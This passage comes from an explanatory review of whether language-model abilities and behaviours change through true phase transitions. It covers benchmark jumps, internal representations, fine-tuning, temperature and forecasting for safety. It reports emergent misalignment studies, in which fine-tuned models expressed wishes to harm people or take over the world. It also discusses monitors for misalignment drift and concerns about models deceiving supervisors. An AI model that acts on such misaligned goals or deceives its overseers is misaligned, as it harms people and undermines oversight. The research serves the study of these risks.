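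They also ran an experiment with Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, 80 times for each setting. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the model with 0.5 billion parameters, when MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero and could not give their answers in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher. The losses at 10% also fell into two groups, and a statistical test confirmed the split (p < 0.001).

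With the same 10% mixture, the model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or above. It also made five passes through the data instead of two, so size may not be the only reason for its scores. Many runs in the higher-scoring group had regained only the answer format, so this experiment is more about relearning a format than acquiring knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues' result explains why single runs jump, and it doesn't require a phase transition. Near a threshold, results fall into two groups that resemble the two peaks of a first-order transition. In such a transition, the valley between the peaks deepens as the system grows. Zhao and colleagues vary a model's size or its data without making a separate quantity large, and the chance of success changes gradually over the sizes they tested.

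### A new description instead of a jump

Krakauer and colleagues think the whole debate about sudden improvement misses what emergence means in other sciences. Someone studying a flowing liquid can ignore its molecules and predict its behaviour from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. The researchers think emergence requires a simpler description of this kind, but the change that allows it need not be abrupt. They would call a language model's ability emergent only if good performance came with new, simpler representations inside the network.

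One account lists five conditions, at least some of which typically hold when something emerges. A new organisation may appear as a system gains parts, or at a critical point. The system may also use compressed representations internally, find new basic elements for encoding regularities, or use what it learned on one task to solve others.

They also distinguish language models from systems like the magnet. A magnet consists of identical parts that follow simple rules, and its order comes from their interactions. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model separately to fit a huge body of human text, so the model's complex behaviour may reflect the complexity of that text. Anyone who claims emergence in a language model should therefore identify both a simpler global description of its behaviour and the local mechanism behind it.

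By this standard, the jump from 8% to 80% in three-digit addition is not evidence of emergence, because a score doesn't show how the model adds. The circuit for modular addition is a much better candidate, because we can predict the network's answers from a few frequencies without knowing its individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues also reject double descent as evidence, because it occurs in ordinary linear regression too. They are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the statistics of a network's weights change form at the peak of the test error.

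This is a strong objection to the use of "emergent" in the earlier literature, because a benchmark score can't establish what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. But their standard is hard to apply. Requiring "at least some" of five conditions leaves much to judgement, and they don't say how much simpler the new description must be. Meeting the standard also wouldn't show that a phase transition had occurred, since a network could acquire a simpler organisation through a smooth crossover.

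Other explanations don't require a jump or a new kind of organisation for each task. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes Sheng Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. If larger models are generally better at using the examples in a prompt, that alone could improve their performance on many tasks at the same time.

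### Claims from two sizes, or from five unrelated models

Two papers from January 2026 examine the internal activity of large models. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compares Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on more than 25,000 written-out chains of reasoning about law, science, code and mathematics. As a model writes, the activity of its last layer traces a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. Anderson counts how many directions are needed to account for 95% of the variation in these paths.

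| Subject | Directions, 8 billion parameters | Directions, 70 billion parameters | Anderson's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 | Crystallisation |
| Science | 237 | 235 | Liquid |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 | Liquid |

The average similarity in direction between paths for legal reasoning also rose from 0.72 to 0.94. Paths for code separated more clearly into clusters, which Anderson calls a lattice. Anderson describes these differences as phase transitions specific to each subject.

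Comparing models with 8 and 70 billion parameters can show that a quantity differs between them, but it can't show a threshold, because the quantity might have changed abruptly at any size in between or gradually over the whole range. Testing more sizes would help trace the curve, but it wouldn't show whether the change sharpens as the system grows, because size is the control parameter here too.

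The comparison has other weaknesses. The smaller model comes from the Llama 3 release and the larger one from Llama 3.1, so they differ in more than size. The value 501 also appears three times, for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both. The repetition could be a coincidence, or 501 could be the highest value the measurement can return. In that case, the apparent stability of mathematics would be meaningless, and the drop in law might be larger than reported.

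Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, come closer to the right design. Their control parameter is depth, meaning how far through the layers a computation has got, and the number of parameters is the size. For an internal state h with d coordinates, their order parameter is

Ω = 1 − (sum of |hᵢ|) / (√d · √(sum of hᵢ²)).

Ω is 0 when all coordinates are equally large and close to 1 when a single one dominates. In a model with 30 billion parameters, Ω jumped from about 0.69 to 0.90 near layer 20, 42% of the way through the model. In a model with 11 billion parameters, it rose from about 0.63 to 0.81. In the smallest models, it stayed below 0.75. Alpay and Kilictas interpret the jump as a change from a liquid to a solid phase in which stable internal objects form.

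The paper offers a finite-size scaling formula only as a hypothesis and reports no exponents or rescaled curves. Its five models come from different families, with different designs and training data, so a difference between a small and a large model may not be due to size. The paper also defines the critical depth as the place where the average of Ω changes most between neighbouring layers, but any uneven curve has such a place, even without a transition.

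Ω can also rise for a much simpler reason, which is that a single coordinate grows. In a state with 4,000 coordinates, where one has size 200 and the rest have size 1, Ω is 0.68. If the large coordinate grows to 600 and the others stay the same, Ω rises to 0.88, an increase nearly as large as the jump in the largest model.

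## Abrupt behaviour changes from fine-tuning, pruning and sampling temperature

A developer can change how a trained language model behaves without making it larger. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small data set, pruning removes some of its units or connections, and the sampling temperature sets how random its choice of words is. Testing many settings of these takes far less computation than training models of many sizes. Researchers have claimed phase transitions for all three.

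### Comparing the outputs on either side

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to look for such changes without choosing an order parameter in advance. They compare the texts a model writes just below some value of the control parameter with those it writes just above, and measure how easily an ideal classifier could tell the two groups apart. If a text has probability P in the lower group and Q in the upper one, their preferred score is

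D = ½ · sum over all texts of (P − Q)² / (P + Q).

It is 0 when the two groups are identical and 1 when they have no text in common.

In one test, models had to say whether it is true or false that a given integer T exceeds 42, with T as the control parameter. Suppose a model answers "True" 10% of the time when T is 42 or less and 90% of the time when T is 43 or more.

1. Start halfway between 42 and 43 and take three integers on each side.
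2. Average the probabilities within each group. "True" has probability 0.1 in the lower group and 0.9 in the upper one.
3. Add up the two outcomes. "True" and "False" each contribute 0.8²/1 = 0.64, and half the sum is 0.64.
4. Move up by one integer. The lower group now includes 43, so its average rises to 0.37 and the score falls to 0.31. The next two scores are 0.10 and 0.

The scores peak at the jump. Real answers have far more than two possible wordings, so Arnold and colleagues sampled about 10,000 ten-token texts at each value of T and used the model's probabilities to estimate the sum. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions, showed a clear peak near T = 42. The Mistral, Llama 3 and Pythia models without such fine-tuning showed none.

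A peak means the output changes faster there than at neighbouring values, but the change can still be gradual. If the probability p of "True" follows a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve, the score for neighbouring integers is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½ however gently the curve rises.

A peak also does not show what caused it. When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer splits numbers from 2021 onwards into two tokens. Some peaks during training came from a single odd snapshot, and the outputs before and after it were similar. Arnold and colleagues use "phase transition" for any sudden shift in qualitative behaviour, and they did not test whether the peaks become sharper as any measure of size increases.

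### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment; a misaligned model is one whose behaviour conflicts with human values. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had chosen because they gave interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance.

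Betley and colleagues' result compares models after different kinds of training, so it doesn't show whether the change was sudden. The claim that it was sudden comes from Edward Turner and colleagues, who built smaller test cases, or "model organisms", in the same year. They replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, even when training could change only a rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

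The adapter has so few numbers that one can follow its direction from step to step. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes Turner and colleagues' finding as a phase transition in which the adapter learns a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. To find where the adapter's path turns, Turner and colleagues drew two arrows from its position at a given step, one to its position five steps earlier and one to its position five steps later. The cosine of the angle between the arrows is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and +1 if it doubles back.

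Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this test on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. They asked each snapshot eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model grade the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. Answers counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a cutoff that could itself exaggerate a jump. Misalignment did appear, and the cosine spiked near step 200. But the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not recur when they made the model safe and then misaligned again. Instead, the adapter's direction swung back and forth throughout training.

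This is a fairly serious failure to replicate, although the comparison has a flaw. Rao and colleagues compared the spike in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from a larger, rank-32 adapter. They also found that the data can easily create an apparent jump. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to make a misaligned model safe again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this sudden recovery disappeared once the lengths matched.

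### When behaviour changes during fine-tuning

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and compared how the versions completed 240 sentences on subjects such as power and violence. GPT-4o became misaligned, but among the open models, only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 did so with both random seeds. In one DeepSeek run, the two versions stayed about equally aligned until step 8 of roughly 40, then diverged sharply. By then, the model had already learned 93% of the insecure coding task, which was also the average over all seven affected runs.

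The late onset depends partly on how Schreiber and Goldstein defined it, as the last snapshot without a statistically significant difference between the versions. With more completions per snapshot, they could have detected smaller differences, so a gradual change might have appeared to begin earlier. The onset also depends on the data. All 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task.

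They suggest that emergent misalignment requires a minimum model size, since it appeared consistently only in models above about 200 billion parameters and its severity increased with size (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models). But they tested no open model between 120 and 235 billion parameters, and the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned with only one of its two seeds. Model size is the control parameter in this comparison. Testing for sharpening would require checking whether the change takes up a smaller share of training in larger models of the same family.

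In 2025, Arnold and Lörch studied what else changes during such fine-tuning by dividing the total shift in a model's output into components such as style, persona and alignment. As Schreiber and Goldstein report, alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A share this small is unsurprising given how the score works. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's wording so much that an ideal classifier could always identify the new version, giving a total score of 1. If the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0% to 6%, the score for the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" alone is 0.03.

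A peak in the full output distribution can therefore come almost entirely from a change in style. Arnold and Lörch's alignment measure is a better order parameter for misalignment, and it changed at a different time from the peak.

Other internal measures may do better than the adapter's turns. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal activity of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along seven fixed directions related to alignment. One combination of these directions accounted for 79% of the variation. On 468 snapshots from held-out data sets, monitors based on this activity missed 1.8% of the misaligned models and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. Such a monitor can work whether the drift is sudden or gradual, so its accuracy is not evidence of a transition. In *What Shapes Emergent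 Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward.

### Sampling temperature

A language model gives each possible next token a score z and chooses that token with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, the probabilities become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. At low temperatures a model often repeats the same phrase, and at high temperatures it writes nonsense.

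Arnold and colleagues found two peaks for Pythia's smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Its output stops being almost deterministic near the first peak, at about T = 0.02, and becomes random near the second, at about T = 0.5. They suggest that the second may be only a crossover, because it also occurs in a model that picks words by their overall frequency, without using the context. Even a single choice between two tokens can produce a similar peak. If the tokens' scores differ by 1.2, the average energy (minus the logarithm of the probability at T = 1) changes fastest at T = 0.5.

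Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, varied a size, the length of the text. They had Pythia models write 10,000 texts for each temperature and length, and labelled each word with its part of speech. Their main measure was the variance between texts in the share of proper nouns, multiplied by the number of labels N. If each word has a 10% chance of being a proper noun, independently of the others, this measure is 0.09 at any length. If instead each text gets stuck in its own repetition, so that half the texts contain no proper nouns and half contain 20%, the measure is 0.01N, or about 2.6 for 256 words and 10 for 1,024.

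Below a temperature T of about 1, the measure grew in proportion to the text length N, up to the longest texts of 1,024 labels. Above that temperature, it levelled off. Near T = 1, the correlation between proper nouns fell roughly as the distance between them to the power −0.2. Nakaishi and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in models trained on five other languages. The pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared after about 128 of 143,000 steps, so it depends on what the model has learned.

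This is much better evidence than a single steep curve, but the texts cannot grow without limit in the same model. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being chosen. If the model can read only a fixed number of earlier tokens, every repetition must therefore eventually end, and correlations die out over long enough distances. The repetitive state may last extremely long without being a true phase, as in Chover's finite networks. A true transition would require the number of tokens the model can read to grow with the text.

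Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that natural language itself is at a critical point. They also note that the model's predictions fit human text best at T = 1. That would be true even without a transition, because training fits the probabilities at that temperature.

Power-law correlations can also arise because sentences have a nested structure, like the branches of a tree. If each level of the tree doubles the distance between two words and multiplies their correlation by 0.87, the correlation falls as the −0.2 power of distance. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) applies sampling temperature to an artificial language with this structure, so training and network design don't affect the results. As the title indicates, the power laws appear without an apparent critical temperature.

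Several other statistics change near T = 1. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *Zipf’s and Heaps’ Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts*, found that generated text follows two laws of human writing, Zipf’s law of word frequencies and Heaps’ law of vocabulary growth, only in a narrow range of temperatures. The best temperature was close to 1 for most base models but higher for models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Nakaishi and colleagues note that some modern models rarely repeat themselves even well below T = 1. They suggest that these models can produce stretches of natural text longer than people normally need.

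A peak that grows with system size can be misleading evidence of a critical point. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes language-model agents that influence one another on square grids of several sizes. The sensitivity of their collective opinion peaked at a certain temperature, and for one language model the peak grew with grid size at nearly the rate known from the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet on a grid. The paper rules out an Ising-type critical point and attributes the match to a steep crossover, caused by a bias that acts like an external field.

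### Switching off units in a trained network

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, studied small networks that classify handwritten digits. They used dropout, which switches off a random selection of hidden units each time the network runs, so no unit was permanently removed. The two control parameters were the dropout rates during training and testing. They measured size by the number of training examples N, which ranged from 10,000 to 60,000.

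Pan and colleagues found that the test loss changes roughly as N^α, where N is the amount of training data, and used the sign of α to define three phases. In eumentia, which occurs with little dropout, α is negative, so more data helps. In dementia, which occurs with little dropout during training but a lot during testing, α is positive, so networks trained on more data do worse. In amentia, which occurs with a lot of dropout during training, α is close to zero because the network hardly learns.

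At a training dropout rate of 0.1, the loss curves for different N crossed at a testing rate p of about 0.60. Pan and colleagues compare this boundary to the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, which occurs in certain two-dimensional materials and sharpens very slowly with size. They rescaled the horizontal axis to

(p − p_c) · (ln N)^(1/σ),

where p_c is the critical rate, and got the best match between the curves at σ = 0.8. The standard value for that transition is 0.5.

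The test cannot distinguish Pan and colleagues' preferred formula from an ordinary power law. In both fits, the boundary narrows by about 20% between 10,000 and 60,000 examples. Neither fit matches the data within the measurement errors. The reduced chi-squared, which should be about 1, is 26.6 for the preferred formula and 27.4 for the power law. Pan and colleagues report that their formula fits better on average, but over the five training dropout rates they list, its average reduced chi-squared is about 124, compared with 123 for the power law.

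A simpler possible explanation for the crossing is that α increases smoothly with p and is zero at p_c. Near that point, the loss would be proportional to e^(k(p − p_c)·ln N), where k is the slope of α. The curves would then cross at p_c and match when plotted against (p − p_c)·ln N, which is Pan and colleagues' formula with σ = 1. Their fitted values of σ, from 0.8 to 1.1, are close to this. With unlimited data, there would still be a sharp boundary between rates at which more data helps and rates at which it hurts, but explaining the curves doesn't require anything like the growing correlations at a magnet's critical point.

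Varying the size of the network might be more informative. Pan and colleagues report that the boundary between networks that can learn and those that cannot becomes sharper as the hidden layers widen from 100 to 200 units, but they did not measure how much sharper.

### Which studies varied a size

| Study | Control parameter | What it made larger | Did the change sharpen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Number in the prompt, temperature, training step | Nothing | Not tested |
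| Rao and colleagues | Fine-tuning step | Nothing | Not tested; no reproducible internal transition |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Fine-tuning step, model size | Nothing separate from model size | Not tested |
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Temperature | Length of text | Correlations kept growing below T ≈ 1 and levelled off above it |
| *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* | Temperature | Number of agents | The peak grew, but probably because of a crossover |
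| Pan and colleagues | Dropout rates | Number of training examples | By about 20%, according to the fits |

Nakaishi and colleagues have the strongest case, because their measure grows with text length on one side of the boundary and stops growing on the other. Pan and colleagues show that the effect of extra data reverses, but their range of N is too narrow to establish the type of transition. The behaviour change in emergent misalignment has been reproduced, but only in some models and with some data, and the evidence for a sudden internal change is weak.

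## What sudden change implies for forecasts and safety

Developers learn about risks mostly by testing models that already exist. If behaviour can change abruptly between one model and a larger one, these tests may miss an ability or a goal that makes the larger model dangerous. Huberman and Hogg's warning about small prototypes was an early form of this argument. Today's version has five steps:

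1. Larger models can do things that smaller ones can't.
2. Some of these changes are so abrupt that measurements on smaller models give no hint of them.
3. Nobody can calculate in advance where they will happen.
4. Dangerous abilities, or goals that conflict with human values, can appear in the same way.
5. A developer may therefore build a dangerous model without any warning.

### Steinhardt and the sharp left turn

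In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that people should expect larger AI systems to behave in qualitatively new ways. He calls any such change emergence and reserves "phase transition" for the sharp ones. His definition of emergence covers both the chain reaction that starts suddenly once enough uranium is packed closely together and the gradual move into specialised jobs as a population grows.

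Steinhardt's main examples from AI are cheap storage, faster hardware, GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and grokking. Cheap storage made machine learning practical by the 1990s, and faster hardware did the same for deep networks in the 2010s. Because the gaps between the examples shrink, he expects trends to break more and more often. He acknowledges that the list probably favours recent and striking cases. The examples are also hard to compare, since cheap storage changed a whole field over about a decade and grokking happens within one run of a small network. Steinhardt notes that empirical findings often hold surprisingly far beyond the original data, and he doesn't reject extrapolation.

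Soares (2022) makes a stronger claim in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects a "sharp left turn", when AI systems begin to work well in settings far from their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He predicts that their alignment will not carry over to these settings. In a follow-up, he adds that the turn seems likely to break many of the alignment properties a system already has.

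Only the claim about capabilities is about the kind of sudden change physicists study. Even proof of a phase transition in ability would not establish what happens to a model's goals, which need their own order parameter. In Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning experiments, models had learned most of a harmful coding task before their answers on other subjects became misaligned. Skill and alignment can therefore change at different times. However, those models were trained on deliberately bad data, while Soares's claim is about what happens when capabilities grow.

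Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution doesn't support the claim. A commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse*, a review of the debate, expects capabilities to grow fairly smoothly, so that developers can learn from each generation and correct what is missing before the next. The commenter makes an exception for AI systems that improve themselves, especially without human involvement. Someone replied that the absence of a sharp left turn so far is weak evidence that there will never be one. That objection is fair, but it isn't evidence that a turn will happen.

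The review also presents the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes. The physics of phase transitions can't settle this disagreement.

### Sharp changes can be predictable

Abrupt changes can be predictable. Physicists calculated the storage limit of the binary perceptron decades before mathematicians came close to proving it. Lubana and colleagues correctly predicted how the point at which an ability appears would shift with the number of properties in their artificial language. With a working theory, a sharp threshold is easier to forecast than a gradual change because it has a definite location.

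Gradual changes can also surprise us, because a short test usually gives a score of zero while successes are rare. The surprise comes from lacking a theory and measuring coarsely, and a sharp change makes both problems worse.

No one has shown that the abilities of large language models appear at true phase transitions, and some of the reported jumps disappear when performance is measured with smoother scores. This weakens the claim that results from smaller models can't help predict the abilities of larger ones. But it is only modestly reassuring, because it doesn't give anyone a way to calculate the scale at which a particular ability will appear.

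### How many jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Individual skills can also change suddenly while the overall trend stays smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, or quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. They assume that a network learns the most frequently used pieces first and that the k-th piece matters for a share of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. If each missing piece adds the same loss to the examples that need it, the average loss of a network with the first n pieces is a constant it can never remove plus a term proportional to n^(−α).

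Suppose α = 1, so the frequencies fall as 1/k², and the loss is 1 on examples whose piece is missing and 0 on the others. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, doubling the network's parameter count doubles n.

| Pieces learned | Average loss | Loss on examples that need piece 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.008 | 0 |

The average loss roughly halves with each doubling, while the loss on examples that need piece 30 drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. Learning that piece lowers the average by only about 3%. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 for the Pythia language models. At that value, learning piece 30 would lower the removable part of the loss by about 0.3%, and someone watching only the average would not notice it.

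They tested the idea on a data set that combined 500 versions of the parity task, some much more common than others. The average loss fell as a power law, and networks learned most individual versions suddenly. A later theoretical paper, *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025), analyses two-layer networks in which many abrupt learning curves on different timescales add up to a smooth power law.

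Real language models fit this picture less well. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting the tokens in this larger group requires many pieces. They also concede that learning may be gradual, and that some abrupt drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law of subtasks from percolation, but its model suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. So we can't determine from a smooth average whether it hides sudden jumps.

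### A steep benchmark and a steady index

Results from 2026 show both patterns. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out. When it launched in March, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, or 0.50% in ARC Prize's revised figures. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. These scores are the closest available to a like-for-like comparison, provided the harness did not change between March and September.

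An S-shaped curve fits this apparent jump well. A logistic curve through 0.50% in March and 62.7% in early September passes through about 30% in late July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% that month. One intermediate point is a weak test, but the record is compatible with a crossover in which some underlying ability improved at a steady rate.

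The scoring rule adds to the steepness. For each level that a model completes, the rule squares the ratio of human actions to the model's actions. A model that needs four times as many actions as a person gets 6%, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs the same number gets 100%. But the rule can't explain the whole rise, because a model first has to complete the level.

Training aimed at such games may also have contributed. The Decoder describes Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. A jump on one benchmark is therefore not evidence of an equal jump in general ability.

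The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has risen much more steadily. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, according to the *Epoch impact report 2025*. Its units are arbitrary. Globaia explains that the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The newest record on Epoch's index is 174, which Claude Fable 5.2 reached in November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it above the trend but caution that it is only one data point. From o1's 142.7 in December 2024, the record rose by an average of about 15 points a year up to Astra and 16.5 up to Fable 5.2, although Epoch changed its scoring method in the meantime. Averaging hides jumps in individual abilities, as in the quantisation model, so the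 index's steady rise is weak evidence about any single dangerous ability. It is evidence against the idea that all abilities jumped together in 2026.

### Why calendar time is not a control parameter

Both trends have dates on the horizontal axis, and nobody can vary the date while holding everything else fixed, as one can with a magnet's temperature. Between March and September 2026, the record-holding models changed in design, training and developer. We can't tell from a steep rise over those months which of these changes mattered, or whether the score would have risen gradually if only one of them had varied.

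*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) attributes large recent gains on mathematics and science tests mostly to new training techniques, with little need for larger training runs.

Even a clear bend in a trend can be hard to explain. Epoch AI estimated that growth in its index sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year around April 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* looks for the cause of a similar bend in the length of tasks that models can complete. Training on human ratings began in 2022, too early to explain it. Models that reason in writing before they answer are a better candidate, but the first one to do so natively came out in September 2024, months after the faster trend began. A bend in a graph of progress against time is therefore not enough to identify a threshold in some training variable, which could also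 be crossed without producing a bend.

### Warning signs

Physics gives some reason to hope for warnings before a continuous transition. As the Curie–Weiss magnet approaches its critical temperature, it responds more strongly to a weak field and recovers more slowly from disturbances, so someone who measured either quantity could see the transition coming. Under a simple rule in which the magnet moves towards its equilibrium value at a rate proportional to the difference, a small disturbance takes about 11 units of time to fade at T = 1.1 and about 101 at T = 1.01.

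First-order transitions may give almost no warning. At T = 0.5, lowering the field from 0.1 to zero raises the magnet's response only from about 0.12 to 0.20, yet at zero the downward state becomes as stable as the upward one. Below zero, the response of the now metastable upward state grows, reaching about 0.9 at a field of −0.2, but random fluctuations may flip a small magnet into the downward state before then.

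Applying these signs to AI requires repeated measurements. Fluctuations near a boundary can appear as differences between training runs, as in Bi and colleagues' experiments on grokking. Frontier runs cost too much to repeat, but repeating smaller ones can help. If 10% of training runs at some size would acquire an ability, there is a 90% chance that a single run won't show it, but about a 35% chance that none of ten independent runs will. There will also be false alarms, because a steep crossover can produce a peak in fluctuations too.

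Measures of a network's internal activity can show changes before its scores do. Researchers could track the circuits for modular addition and induction because they already knew what each one does. But if no model has shown an ability, researchers have no finished circuit to look for. A monitor may still detect known warning signs, such as a shift towards misaligned traits during fine-tuning, but that is little evidence that it would detect unfamiliar ones.

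### Predicting abilities before they appear

PulseAugur's *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* summarises two rules that Steinhardt has also proposed for predicting emergent abilities. The first is that abilities that would lower the training loss are likely to appear, and the second is that larger models replace simple rules of thumb with more complex ones. He worries especially that models might learn to deceive their supervisors, or to choose actions for their long-term consequences. The rules suggest which abilities to look for, but not the model size or date at which they will appear.

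The quantisation model could in principle predict how much training data a network needs before a skill appears. If a skill helps with one training example in a million and a network needs 1,000 such examples to learn it, the skill should appear after about a billion examples. Michaud and colleagues proposed forecasting from such frequencies but did not predict a new ability this way. Such a prediction would require identifying which texts use the skill and knowing how many of them the network needs.

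OpenAI published a much larger data set for this question in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on text they had not trained on. If the losses use natural logarithms, they convert into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives the correct next token.

| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
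|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further abilities, as yet unknown |

The last two rows draw on Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki stresses that it was unclear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted where on this scale the abilities would fall. This was a clear failure of prediction, even though the loss itself was closely watched.

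The mathematics case is more encouraging about detection. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, so it noticed when a model at about 0.76 began to solve them. Evaluators can prepare a test for an ability without knowing when the ability will appear.

Loss also leaves out much of what determines ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart. He attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to later stages of training and to reasoning models. He also cites Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph may be a measurement artefact. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the test data come from OpenAI's own code. Microsoft's AI chief objects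 that different developers' values aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Short-range forecasts on existing benchmarks have done better. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* said that extending the trend would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests, but only 62.7% with the Standard harness. This was much easier to forecast than an ability nobody has thought to test, because the benchmark already existed and the score had begun to rise.

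### Spacing tests and setting margins

A developer who doesn't know where a threshold lies can still limit how much a model grows between tests. In the fit to GPT-3's arithmetic scores, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% over a 29-fold increase in size. Testing after every doubling would give about five measurements during that rise, while a jump to a model 30 times as large could skip all of it. A sharper change might fit between two doublings, so no spacing catches every change. The safety margin therefore has to cover abilities a model might gain by the next test, even if it showed no sign of them at the last one.

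Developers should space tests according to what they are changing. This may be computation or the amount of data for a larger training run, or the number of training steps for fine-tuning. A new training method needs its own tests even if the model stays the same size. Tests can also record partial progress, such as whether a model completes three steps of a ten-step attack or none.

A score of zero also needs a margin of error. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

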